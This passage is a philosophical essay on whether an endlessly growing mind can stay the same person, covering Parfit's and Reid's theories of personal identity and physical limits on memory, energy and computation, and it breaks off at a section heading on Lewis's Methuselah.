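# Whether a Mind Can Grow Without Limit and Keep Some Features Constant

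## What it means for a mind to grow without limit and stay the same in some respect

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge poses a dilemma about immortality. He supposes that, in the best case, people themselves become the minds that surpass humans and can live as long as the universe allows. He argues that a mind whose capacity never increases cannot live forever, because within a few thousand years it would be more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. The mind therefore has to grow. But once it has grown great enough and looks back, Vinge asks, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

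Vinge offers no calculation for his claim that a mind of fixed size would repeat itself after a few thousand years, and whether it must is a question for counting and physics. On the other side of the dilemma, he does not suppose that a mind loses anything by growing. It would be "everything the original was, but so much vastly more", and he later adds that knowledge, memory and thought need never disappear. Even so, its kinship with the original may be gone. Whether such a mind has stayed the same depends on what "the same" means, which Vinge leaves open.

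Imagine a woman named Marta who is thirty and repairs violins. She cannot bring herself to lie, she clearly remembers falling off a harbour wall when she was six, and she thinks about her brother every day. Suppose she finds a way to enlarge her mind a little each year, and never stops.

### Growing, and growing without limit

A mind's growth is unbounded if its memory or abilities eventually pass any fixed limit and stay above it, however slowly they grow. Growing every year is not enough. If Marta adds one unit of memory in the first year, half a unit in the second, a quarter in the third, and keeps halving the amount, she grows forever but never adds as much as two units in total. If she instead adds one unit, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, and continues that pattern, she eventually passes every limit, though she needs 12,367 years to add more than ten units and over 10^43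 years to add a hundred. A mind might also grow in only one respect, storing ever more memories without getting better at reasoning about them.

Vinge distinguishes a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster, which he calls weakly superhuman, from one that can do more. He suggests that a dog's mind run at very high speed would be unlikely to reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life, though the result might be different if the dog's mind were rewired first. If Marta only thought faster, she would presumably reach Vinge's tape loop in less calendar time.

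The physical system that runs a mind is its substrate. Marta's is a brain inside a skull, so to grow without limit, her mind would eventually need more substrate than she was born with, or a different one. Vinge reports general agreement at a 1992 workshop that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. That is weak support, since the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" and its participants were not a neutral sample.

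### Identity, similarity and Reid's officer

Two questions about Marta at the age of three thousand are easily confused: whether that being is Marta, and whether it is like her. Derek Parfit (1984) illustrates the difference in *Reasons and Persons* with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike but are still two balls. If one is painted red, it no longer resembles its earlier self, but it is the same ball. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, which is different from being similar, even perfectly so. Locke had made the underlying point in the seventeenth century, in *Of Identity and Diversity*, that things in two places at the same moment are two things, however hard they are to tell apart.

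Everyday speech blurs the difference between being the same person and being the same sort of person. When people say that someone is "not the same person" since an accident, they usually mean that she is no longer the same sort of person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that this presupposes she still exists. A thing can survive great change. Parfit's example is the Camberwell Beauty, a butterfly that is one organism as egg, caterpillar, chrysalis and winged adult. Smaller changes can destroy a thing. An artist who repaints a self-portrait as a portrait of his father has destroyed the first picture, though the two pictures look more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly do. Parfit also mentions a view on which some changes of character are so drastic that the original person ceases to exist.

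Locke held, at least as his critics read him, that memory links a person at one time to a person at another. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid attacked this view in 1785 with a story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* gives in full. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, when he still remembers the flogging. Much later, as a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

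Suppose that someone is the same person as an earlier person if and only if they remember that earlier person's experiences. The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the boy. The general remembers the standard, so the general is the officer. Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C, so the general is the boy. But the general does not remember the flogging, so the theory also implies that he is not the boy, which is a contradiction.

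Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modernised text of Reid's *Memory*, thinks this objection is unfair to Locke. Locke may have meant that memory is one sufficient condition for identity and taken the ordinary logic of identity for granted, in which case the general is the same person as the boy because both are the same person as the officer. Parfit makes much the same repair with two definitions. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as the link between a memory and the experience remembered, the link between an intention and the act that fulfils it, or the persistence of a belief, desire or trait. It comes in degrees, from thousands of links down to one. Parfit calls it strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of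 strong connectedness. Continuity is transitive, unlike strong connectedness, so the boy and the general can be continuous even with few or no direct links between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the direct links as causal. A later being is connected with Marta if its mental states are as they are in large part because of hers, by the right sort of causal route. This account covers the hours when she is not remembering anything, since most of her beliefs on waking are ones she had the night before that persisted while she slept.

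Reid's general and Vinge's immortal face different problems. The general has lost his direct link to the boy, while the immortal may have lost no links at all. Marta could have as many direct links to herself at thirty after three thousand years as she had a week after she began to grow, because a mind's growth does not by itself reduce their number.

### Five things that could stay constant

An invariant is a feature that stays the same through every change in a series. If Marta says she wants something about her to be an invariant, she could mean at least five different things.

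Marta may want one trait to stay unchanged, such as her refusal to lie. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who wants this for his ideals. He is a young socialist who will inherit great estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Everything else about him may change. A trait can also appear without any link to the past. A stranger who never lies has Marta's honesty but is in no sense a continuation of her.

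Marta might keep a complete, permanent record of her fall from the harbour wall, but keeping a record is not quite the same as remembering. In another of Parfit's cases, a climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious. When the climber recovers, his companion tells him what the shout was. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from what his companion told him, so he does not remember it in the ordinary sense. If Marta has forgotten her fall by the age of three thousand and looks it up, she is in much the same position. Parfit also defines a wider sense of memory that allows any reliable cause, and an apparent memory she regained from her archive might count in that sense.

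A growing mind might also keep constant the share of its activity that it gives to something. Say that at thirty Marta gives one waking thought in twenty to her brother. If she comes to have a thousand times as many thoughts a day, and the number about him stays the same, he gets one in twenty thousand. To hold the share at one in twenty, she would have to think about him a thousand times as often. Dilution is the shrinking of an early part's share, which can happen even when the record of that part is perfect. A steady share would not protect the record, since Marta could keep giving her brother one thought in twenty while her memory of him grew less and less like the man she knew.

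Or she may care only about an unbroken line of descent, in which each year's Marta has strong connections to the Marta of the year before. Reid noted that people call a regiment the same a century later, when none of its original members remain, and a warship the same after repairs have replaced all its planks and timbers. He thought this was only something that "for the conveniency of speech, we call identity", and he did not extend it to persons. Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) applies the idea to minds, describing beings with everlasting bodies whose direct psychological links reach only a limited distance in time. When one of them says "I spent a period doing such and such", listeners cannot assume that the speaker remembers the period, had a similar character then, or is still pursuing any plan formed in it. Parfit suggests the terms "ancestral self" and "descendant self" where there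 is only continuity, and keeps "past self" and "future self" for cases where there is some connectedness. Marta at thirty might be an ancestral self of the being at three thousand without being, in any degree, one of its past selves.

The fifth possibility is a fixed rule or direction for changing. Marta could adopt a rule never to accept an enlargement that she would still refuse after a year's thought. Or she could set a direction by requiring every change to leave her understanding more than she did before. Either can stay in force while everything it governs changes. Under the rule, she could even lose her honesty, as long as she consented at the time. It is unclear whether the rule also applies to itself. If it does, a later Marta could repeal it without breaking it.

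In practice, a mind could stay the same in some of these ways and not in others. Suppose that by the age of four hundred, Marta tells a lie when kindness seems to call for one. Her archive still holds the harbour wall, but she has not opened it for two centuries, and she rarely thinks of her brother. Each year has led into the next, and she has never broken her rule. She has kept the record, the line of descent and the rule, but lost the trait and the share. Suppose instead that she had stayed scrupulously honest until a disaster destroyed her, and engineers had then built a new Marta from the archive, honesty included. The new Marta would have the trait and the record. Whether the line of descent had held would depend on whether being rebuilt by engineers from an archive is the right kind of causal connection.

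### Is it still Marta?

None of this settles whether the later being is the same individual as her. There are two broad views of what would make them the same individual.

On the reductionist view, a person's survival consists only in physical or psychological relations, such as the continued existence of a brain or the continuity of a mental life. Parfit, following David Hume, compares a person to a nation, which exists, but only in the sense that its citizens live together in certain ways on a territory. So the question "is it the same one?" can be empty. If a club lapses and some of its members later start a club with the same name and rules, there may be no fact about whether it is the old club, even for someone who knows everything that happened. Similarly, a reductionist could know everything about how Marta grew and find no further fact about whether she was still there.

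Non-reductionists hold that identity is a further fact beyond all these relations, usually because they take a person to be a separately existing thing, such as a soul. Parfit notes a version of the view without this separate thing. Reid holds that the self is indivisible, so its identity has no degrees. On his view, the being at three thousand is either wholly Marta or not Marta at all, however much of her it has kept. Parfit (1982) remarks that both sides accept this account of their disagreement.

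### What evidence could settle

Arguments from counting and physics can in principle show whether a mind of fixed size must repeat itself, and whether the universe has enough room and energy for a mind that keeps growing. Theories of personal identity bear on whether the grown being would be Marta, and on whether she should care about that or about something else. Given the rates of growth and forgetting, simple arithmetic can show how fast early memories shrink as a share of the whole. Whether a person could revise everything except the values by which she judges revisions is partly a question of coherence, which philosophical argument can help answer.

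Proofs about agents that rewrite their own programs can cover an endless series of changes, because induction applies to every step. They hold only for agents that meet their assumptions, and Marta may not. Studies of people and animals can show which traits and memories lasted, but only over short lives and modest growth. Experimenters can repeatedly enlarge an artificial network under controlled conditions and measure how much of its earlier behaviour remains each time. Both kinds of study cover only finitely many changes, so they can refute the claim that a feature always survives growth but cannot prove it.

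## Why an endless life must repeat or expand, and what physics allows

Vinge claimed that a mind of fixed size would become a tape loop after a few thousand years. In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave a rigorous version of this claim, on a far longer timescale, as a dilemma for anyone who hopes to live forever. A mind with a fixed number of possible states must eventually return to a state it has been in before. Its memories are part of that state, so they return too, and the mind doesn't remember the earlier occasion. A mind that keeps gaining new states can avoid this, but it will eventually use up every experience that resembles its original ones and have to move on to stranger ones without end. Schwitzgebel asks whether a person today should care more about that remote being than about a stranger.

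### Counting the states of a brain

Schwitzgebel's figures are deliberately generous. He allows a human brain 10^14 neurons, a thousand times his figure for actual brains, and gives each neuron 10^14 distinguishable states. He counts any difference in any one neuron over a ten-second stretch as a different experience. The number of possible experiences is 10^14 multiplied by itself 10^14 times, which is 10^(1.4×10^15), or a 1 followed by 1.4 quadrillion zeros. The time needed to live through them is about the same power of ten in seconds or in years, since changing the unit alters the exponent by less than ten.

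If Marta has N possible states and lives through N + 1 moments, at least two of those moments must share a state, whichever states she visits. She may never spend ten seconds believing that she is Napoleon, because infinite time does not guarantee that everything possible happens. The decimal 0.101001000100001..., in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, goes on forever and never contains a 9. But ruling some states out makes N smaller, so a repetition is guaranteed sooner.

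The same decimal illustrates why avoiding repetition requires growing memory. Its digits never settle into a cycle, but a machine that prints them has to keep count of how many zeros come next, and that count eventually becomes too large for any fixed memory to store.

Marta is not a closed system, either, because new people and new weather keep affecting her. Her brain can therefore return to an earlier state without the same events following. But if her experience depends only on what happens in her brain, she has the same experience each time her brain is in that state. If experience also depends on her surroundings, we can count the states of brain and surroundings together. These also run out unless the surroundings keep growing.

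### Boredom comes long before repetition

A mind that returned exactly to an earlier state would feel as fresh or as jaded as it had the first time, so the repetition itself could not bore it. Boredom requires some memory of similar things, and it could set in long before any exact repetition.

Bernard Williams made this the centre of his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case. Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her at forty-two for three hundred years. She has grown cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take any more. Three hundred years contain only about a billion ten-second moments, so she has been through only a small fraction of her possible brain states. On Williams's reading, she has run out of things that could matter to a woman of her character.

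Williams sets two conditions for an endless life that a person could reasonably want. The one who lives it must be that same person, and the life must make sense given the aims the person has now. If Elina's character stays constant, she becomes bored. If it changes enough to give her new interests, the later life may no longer serve any aim she has today. Growth in memory alone would not solve this problem, because it depends on what a particular character can find worthwhile and not, as in Schwitzgebel's dilemma, on the number of possible states.

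John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked a large class of repeatable pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer. Nobody wants these continuously, but they stay attractive when spaced out and mixed with other things. Other pleasures exhaust themselves. For example, a person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may have no reason to climb it again. Fischer adds that a person can look forward to a future in which her character has changed, provided the changes come about in ways she can accept, as many do in ordinary lives.

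This reply works better for pleasures than for projects. A person of fixed ability can complete only a limited number of significant projects, so in an endless life she would eventually run out. Marta might enjoy her breakfast forever, but after a hundred thousand years she might have nothing left to learn from any violin.

Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers the problem in a world where technology has solved every practical difficulty and people can change their own natures. His example of a repeatable pleasure, quoted in *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is a cup of tea. Decades of study might permanently use up a person's interest in Shakespeare, but tea is "quite renewable", and the 162,330th cup, drunk on a two-hundredth birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all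 possible art. If she did, he suggests, she could slightly change her criteria for what is interesting each time she ran out, and so learn to draw finer distinctions.

Williams's difficulty applies to that suggestion too. Each adjustment may be small, but a person who has to keep making them will end up with interests that her earlier self would not recognise. If her criteria instead repeated in a cycle, she would return to art she had already exhausted and find it fresh only if she had forgotten it.

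Bostrom also describes a life that has stopped developing but is not monotonous. He compares it to a "living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules and within fixed bounds. He says it has sameness at one level and "inexhaustible richness and novelty at other levels". A bounded kaleidoscope has finitely many distinguishable patterns, so its richness is exhaustible in principle. But one with a hundred pieces, each in one of ten positions, has 10^100 patterns, too many for its owner to see them all in practice. Bostrom does not settle whether she would stay interested. Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, finds that the book's open-ended style often leaves its conclusions elusive.

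### How little growth avoids repetition

A mind can avoid exact repetition with very little growth in memory. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states. A mind needs at least T states to live through T moments with no two alike, so b must be at least log2 T. For 10^100 moments, that is 333 bits, about enough to store 42 letters of ordinary text. Each further bit doubles the time available. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg 1999), a review of the physical limits on very large minds, gives the same rate, in which memory has to keep ahead of the logarithm of time. That logarithm is the number of bits in a counter that goes up by one at every tick.

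Growth at this rate is slow but unbounded. Marta could achieve it with her yearly additions of one unit, then a half, then a third, and so on. If a unit is one and a half bits and she starts with about 25 spare bits, she can have one distinct moment every second forever.

The brain in Schwitzgebel's calculation corresponds to about 4.7×10^15 bits, or roughly 580 terabytes, which is enough for 10^(1.4×10^15) different moments. A mind of that size would not need to repeat a moment or expand for an extremely long time, so exact repetition is a problem only for an endless life. It does not support Vinge's estimate of a few thousand years, which must concern lives that resemble a loop without repeating exactly.

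The ease of this escape also shows how little it achieves. Suppose Marta lives through the same day over and over, and the only thing that changes is a counter in her head that she never consults. No two of her days are exactly alike, so she has avoided repetition in the mathematical sense. But her life is still monotonous, and her experiences still repeat, because everything in her apart from the counter has a fixed size and keeps returning to the same states.

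So the counting argument applies to each part of a mind separately, and any part that stays within a fixed size must repeat. When a reader suggested to Schwitzgebel that an immortal might go on behaving in human ways, he replied that its human-like part would then have to repeat itself. Marta's refusal to lie is a small part of her, and the argument allows it to stay exactly as it is while her knowledge grows. The argument does rule out a whole life that stays within human bounds and is always new.

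Keeping a full record of a life takes far more memory than keeping its moments distinct. If each moment contains r bits of news, meaning information that Marta could not have worked out from what came before, then T moments have 2^(rT) possible histories. A record that distinguishes them needs rT bits, so its size grows in proportion to the length of the life. At one bit of news per moment, a complete record of 10^100 moments takes 10^100 bits, while 333 bits are enough to keep the moments distinct.

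The one exception is a mind that receives nothing from outside and in which nothing happens by chance. It could store its starting state and a count of the moments since, and recompute any part of its past from these. Marta meets other people, so she couldn't reconstruct her past this way. If her memory grew only with the logarithm of her age, the fraction of her life it could hold would shrink towards zero.

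### Size, speed and unity

A mind that keeps a full record of its life needs space in proportion to how long it has lived, and signals take longer to cross a larger mind. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the most distant parts of a mind must reach each other within a millisecond, the mind can be at most 300 kilometres across, whatever it is made of. If that millisecond must also include a reply, the limit is 150 kilometres.

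A region of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. The Bekenstein bound, which comes from quantum mechanics, limits the number of bits in a region to about 2.6×10^43 times its mass in kilograms times its radius in metres. More mass raises the limit, but Sandberg notes that too much mass in too small a region collapses into a black hole. For a sphere 300 kilometres across, the largest mass that avoids this gives a limit of about 4×10^80 bits. Known materials would hold far less. Sandberg reports an estimate of 5×10^21 bits per cubic centimetre for memory built from individual molecules, and at that density the whole sphere would store about 7×10^43 bits.

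Both figures are enormous, but a mind that grows without limit will eventually exceed them. It then has to become physically larger, so signals take longer to cross it, and it cannot keep both its speed as a whole and its unity. It must either wait for its distant parts before acting as a whole, which slows it down, or let its parts act more and more independently.

Sandberg measures signal delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one of the system's basic elements takes to change state. In a human brain, signals travel about ten centimetres at 100 metres per second and neurons take about a millisecond to change state, so the ratio is roughly one. A human-like mind acts as a whole over some hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculates that such a mind, running at its normal speed with signals moving at the speed of light, could extend about 30,000 kilometres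 before delays began to limit it.

He sketches some giant minds to show what happens beyond that. One of them, Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth, and it stores up to 10^47 bits. Light takes a few hundredths of a second to get from its centre to its surface, but its elements switch in a trillionth of a second, so its ratio is about 4×10^10. By the time a message from the far side reaches an element, that element has gone through tens of billions of steps. Uranos, a swarm of machines around a star, stores up to 10^52 bits, and light takes eleven minutes on average to travel between its distant parts.

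A third design, Chronos, packs 5×10^61 bits into a ball of nuclear matter with a radius of 100 kilometres. This density does not avoid the trade-off, because the elements are so fast that the ratio is the worst of all, around 3×10^20. It is also doubtful that Chronos could exist. Without rotation, its mass would form a black hole with a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, so Sandberg relies on extreme rotation to hold it up.

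Heat is another reason for a large mind to run slowly. A solid sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. In his later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a sphere made of one kind of very small circuit. At full speed, the sphere overheats if its radius exceeds 470 metres. At three per cent of full speed, each circuit gives off a thousandth of the heat, and the radius can reach 470 kilometres. The slower circuits can stay synchronised over distances about thirty times longer, but the sphere is a thousand times wider, so it contains some thirty thousand times as many separately synchronised regions and is less unified.

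### Whether a very large mind is still one

Sandberg thinks a mind might keep a kind of unity despite such delays, much as human brains do. In the brain, low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly and on their own, and slower systems correct them. People still feel that they are one agent acting in the present, and take credit for movements that began before they were aware of them. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could add more levels in the same way, with the highest ones very slow but still feeling as if they were acting in real time. This conjecture is about how things would seem to the highest levels, and it leaves open whether the whole would be one mind or a slow mind served by many fast ones.

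Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, argue that a system may have no definite number of minds. They imagine a computer in orbit in constant contact with 200 robots on the planet below. The system has one mind if the robots only relay pictures and sounds and the computer does all the thinking, and 201 if each robot thinks for itself and the signals carry little information. In an intermediate case, a robot might form a plan to pick one flower while the computer sends a plan to pick another, and the robot follows the stronger plan, wherever it came from. As connections are added one at a time, the system moves from many minds to one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no reason to expect a sharp line along the way, so some intermediate systems are neither definitely one mind nor definitely several.

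Their argument assumes that the unity of a mind depends on how its parts exchange information. If there is instead always a definite number of conscious subjects, they point out, then at some point adding a single connection would turn 201 subjects into one, even though the system would behave almost exactly as before and nobody in it would report a change. That result is uncomfortable but not impossible, and a person who thinks the self is indivisible may accept it.

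Schwitzgebel and Nelson also set distance aside, reasoning that light crosses the gaps without meaningful delay. But the delay does become meaningful for a mind that grows without limit. If Marta keeps her parts running at their original speed as she expands, each part does more and more thinking between messages from the others. She goes through their series in reverse, from one mind towards many, and there may be no moment at which she divides. If she prefers to stay one mind, she can slow her parts down to match her size, but then the rest of the world seems to her to speed up, and she can no longer have a conversation with a brother who has not grown.

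### Endless thought from finite energy

An endless life also needs energy that never runs out. The physicist Freeman Dyson calculated in *Time Without End* (1979) that a finite store could be enough. He assumes that consciousness depends on the structure of a mind and not on the matter in it, so life can move into whatever body suits a cold and empty universe. He also assumes that a copy of a creature built to run at half the temperature has the same experiences at half the speed, a scaling law that he says nobody can yet test.

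Under this law, the power a creature uses falls with the square of its temperature. At half the temperature, it has half as many thoughts per second, and each thought uses half as much energy. By cooling as the universe cools, it can get more and more thoughts from a fixed supply of energy. But the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its power use, so below a certain temperature it can no longer get rid of the heat its thinking produces.

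Dyson's solution is for the creature to hibernate, thinking for part of the time and sleeping for the rest while its radiator keeps shedding heat. In his worked example, both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The total amount of experience then grows without limit as t^(1/4), so it doubles each time the universe becomes sixteen times as old. Power use falls as t^(-9/8), just fast enough for the total energy used over all future time to be finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need 6×10^37 ergs for its endless future, which the Sun gives off in a few hours.

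Dyson also wanted a memory that never stops growing. He thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one must eventually "erase all trace of one's origins" to make room. A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms has a fixed capacity. But the angle between two stars can also store a number, and as the universe expands and the stars recede, more digits of that angle become meaningful. The capacity of such a memory grows with the logarithm of time, which is enough to keep moments distinct but far too slow for a full record. Dyson's immortals would therefore escape exact repetition but lose nearly all of their past. Sandberg doubts that they would manage even this, because the Bekenstein bound applies to analog memory as well. A society that stays within a fixed region must eventually repeat itself, and it can avoid this only by spreading out.

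Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, dispute nearly every step of Dyson's argument. They argue that a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe. Dyson had allowed for this, but hibernation needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and because it consists of finitely many particles, it will eventually fail with nobody awake to repair it. The sleepers also lose thermal contact with their surroundings, because they will only ever absorb a finite number of background photons.

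Krauss and Starkman's most general argument concerns a mind with a finite memory. Computation can in principle use almost no energy if it erases nothing, but a mind that keeps meeting new things has to erase old memories, and each erasure gives off heat. If the mind stops taking in anything new, it can perhaps go on forever, but only by reshuffling the same data, and it can perform only finitely many different computations. Krauss and Starkman allow that such an existence might be a kind of nirvana, but they decline to call it life. They reach the same repeating mind as Schwitzgebel, but from thermodynamics.

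Dyson conceded some points but replied that the core of his argument survives if life uses analog instead of digital computation, as *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports. Barrow and Hervik's *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (2003) adds a possible source of energy. If the universe expands at slightly different rates in different directions, life could draw on the resulting tidal forces and process an infinite number of bits. But that result holds only without a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space that makes the expansion accelerate. Dyson's scheme also fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

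### The limit set by accelerating expansion

In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating at a constant rate, every observer has a horizon, beyond which space expands too fast for light ever to reach them. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this horizon is about 18 billion light years away. Empty space also has a tiny temperature that never falls, so Dyson's creatures cannot keep cooling forever, and each thought requires a minimum amount of energy.

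Krauss and Starkman use these facts in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) to calculate the most that anyone could ever compute. They imagine a shell of self-copying machines that spreads out at nearly the speed of light, turns all the matter it meets into radiation and beams it back to an observer. Machines that go more than halfway to the horizon can never get a signal back, so the observer can collect energy from only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe removes seven eighths of that energy on the way, so the observer receives one sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed to process a bit at the temperature of empty space gives a limit of 1.35×10^120 bits for the whole of the future.

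Dyson estimated that one moment of human awareness involves about 10^23 bits. At that rate, the total is enough for about 10^97 moments of a single human-sized mind. Keeping that many moments distinct takes 323 bits, so a mind like Marta's would run out of energy before it had to repeat itself. It also could not grow without limit. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* puts the information associated with the horizon at about 10^122 bits, an upper bound for any universe with constant dark energy (physicists' term for whatever drives the acceleration). No mind in such a universe would live long enough to face Schwitzgebel's choice between repeating and expanding.

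It is now less certain that dark energy is constant. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a catalogue of exploding stars adds to the evidence that it changes over time. According to *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the final results of a twenty-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory either. The universe's expansion is still accelerating (Lea, 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*). But *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes data that hint at a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and everything will collapse in a Big Crunch.

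An endless life would not become possible just because the acceleration of the universe's expansion weakened. Krauss and Starkman show that as long as the expansion accelerates at all, each observer can draw on only a finite part of the universe. If the acceleration stopped and the expansion continued, their dispute with Dyson would be open again. Dyson found that in a collapsing universe, his creatures would need infinite energy for a finite amount of experience. But according to a proposal by the physicist Frank Tipler, which Sandberg describes, usable energy could rise faster than temperature if the universe collapsed unevenly, and a mind could then fit unlimited thought and memory into the finite time left. Life would have to steer the collapse of the whole universe so that no horizons cut one part off from another, and nobody knows whether quantum gravity would allow the collapse to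 go far enough.

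## How theories of personal identity judge a mind that keeps growing

Suppose that Marta's abilities double every century forever. After ten centuries she can do about a thousand times as much as she could at thirty, and after thirty centuries about a billion times as much. Physical limits would probably stop this growth. If her memory also doubled every century, starting at the size of the brain in Schwitzgebel's calculation, it would pass 10^122 bits, the limit for a universe with constant dark energy, after about 35,000 years. But philosophers want a theory of personal identity to cover possible lives as well as actual ones, so we can ask what each theory implies if her growth never stops.

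The doubling is hardly noticeable from one day to the next, since it comes to 0.7 per cent a year, or about 0.002 per cent a day. Some theories need only compare Marta with the Marta of the day before, while others compare her directly with the woman of thirty. Which comparison a theory makes matters more than how fast she grows.

### Parfit on continuity and what matters

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit sketches a criterion by which people at two times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and no third person who lives at the same time as one of them is continuous with the other. Marta easily meets the first condition, because continuity needs only a chain of strong connections from day to day, and she changes by a tiny fraction each day. She could keep doubling forever without weakening any of those connections.

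The second part deals with branching. Suppose engineers copy Marta's mind onto a computer as her brain stops working, and the copying preserves continuity. Then the copy is Marta. If they copy her onto two computers, the copies are two people, so they cannot both be her, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. On Parfit's criterion, neither is Marta, and she has ceased to exist. Yet each copy has everything that made the single copy count as her, so Parfit concludes that copying her twice is not a failure. Marta has reason to care about continuity and connectedness, and identity seems important only because it normally accompanies them.

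A mind that grows without limit could branch even if it never copies itself. If Marta keeps her parts running at full speed as she expands, signal delays push her from one mind towards many. Once there are two minds, each continuous with Marta at thirty, Parfit's criterion implies that she no longer exists, though she has lost nothing. So on this theory growth can end Marta's identity, but only in a way that Parfit thinks she should not mind.

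She might also grow by merging with other people, which Parfit calls fusion. He imagines a man who likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice fusing with someone who likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The resulting person can have both tastes and both plans. But if one hates red hair and votes Labour while the other loves red hair and votes Conservative, the result is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. Parfit thinks only "the very self-satisfied" would regard such changes as death. Still, some features are lost in every merger, so he treats survival here as a matter of degree.

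Parfit suggests that connectedness is the more important relation. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), he argues that it cannot be irrational to care less about one's further future on the ground that fewer of one's present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. How much Marta should care about the being she will be at three thousand therefore depends on how strongly the two are connected. To judge that, she needs a way to measure connectedness in a mind that has grown a billionfold.

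### More's rule for measuring connectedness

Max More, a philosopher and advocate of radical human enhancement, distinguishes two kinds of change in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014). Deteriorative change weakens or destroys an attribute and puts nothing in its place, as when someone loses the ability to do arithmetic in her head. Augmentative change keeps at least part of an attribute while adding to it or altering it. Getting new eyes that see infrared as well as everything the old ones saw is purely augmentative. If the new eyes see infrared but have poorer night vision, the change is partly deteriorative.

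According to More, an improvement reduces connectedness as much as a decline of the same extent. Suppose Marta has a thousand features and exchanges a hundred of them for better ones. She keeps nine hundred, as many as if a hundred had decayed. She will probably prefer the improvement, but More holds that this preference doesn't affect how connected she is to her earlier self. He allows that a sudden, drastic improvement could replace a person with someone else, just as a massive stroke might.

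He also measures connectedness by how many of the earlier person's features survive in the later one, not by how many of the later person's features were already there. In practice, he says, augmentative changes tend to reduce connectedness less, because they leave more of the old features in place.

The claim and the rule are consistent only if "extent" means how much of the earlier person a change removes or alters. If it also covered additions, learning fifty languages would be a change of great extent, and More would have to count it as a great loss of connectedness, but his rule counts it as no loss.

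Suppose Marta only ever adds features. After ten centuries she has 1,024,000, including all of her original thousand. By More's rule she is completely connected to the woman she was at thirty, and always will be. It is also true that her original features now make up less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, and that their share keeps halving.

Childhood development is a good reason to prefer More's rule. An adult who had kept every feature she had at four would still have many more new features than old ones, and it would be strange to say that learning to read had weakened her connection to the child. Measuring the share of later features that are old also ignores loss. If a disease left Marta with only ten of her features, all ten would be old, so she would count as perfectly connected to her healthy self.

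But More's rule is incomplete too, because it counts surviving features without measuring their influence on what the whole mind does. If a vast mind absorbed ten thousand people and somehow kept every feature of each, the rule would count it as completely connected to all ten thousand. Parfit might accept that each of them survives in it to some degree, but many people would want to know whether their features still had any influence.

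Adding features without losing any is also harder than the example suggests. As More notes, gaining serenity means giving up anger. Other features depend on comparisons. If Marta loves her brother more than anyone else, she can lose that feature by coming to love someone else more, even though she loves him as much as ever. A mind that solves every puzzle instantly has lost the pleasure of being stuck on one. If features like these count, pure addition tightly limits what Marta may add.

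More uses the rule to argue against the philosopher Raymond Martin, who thinks that many people care more about becoming who they want to be than about continuing to exist. Martin imagines a painless operation that makes you stronger, kinder and cleverer, but the more it changes you, the more memories you lose. He expects most people to accept even if the change is large enough to end their identity. More agrees that many would accept, but doubts that they would be giving up their identity. In his view, memories are a small part of a person, most of the improvements are additions, and people would keep their values, which he takes to be the core of identity. Martin's example works only for someone whose ideal self would have hardly any of her present characteristics, and More thinks such people are rare.

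### Lewis's Methuselah

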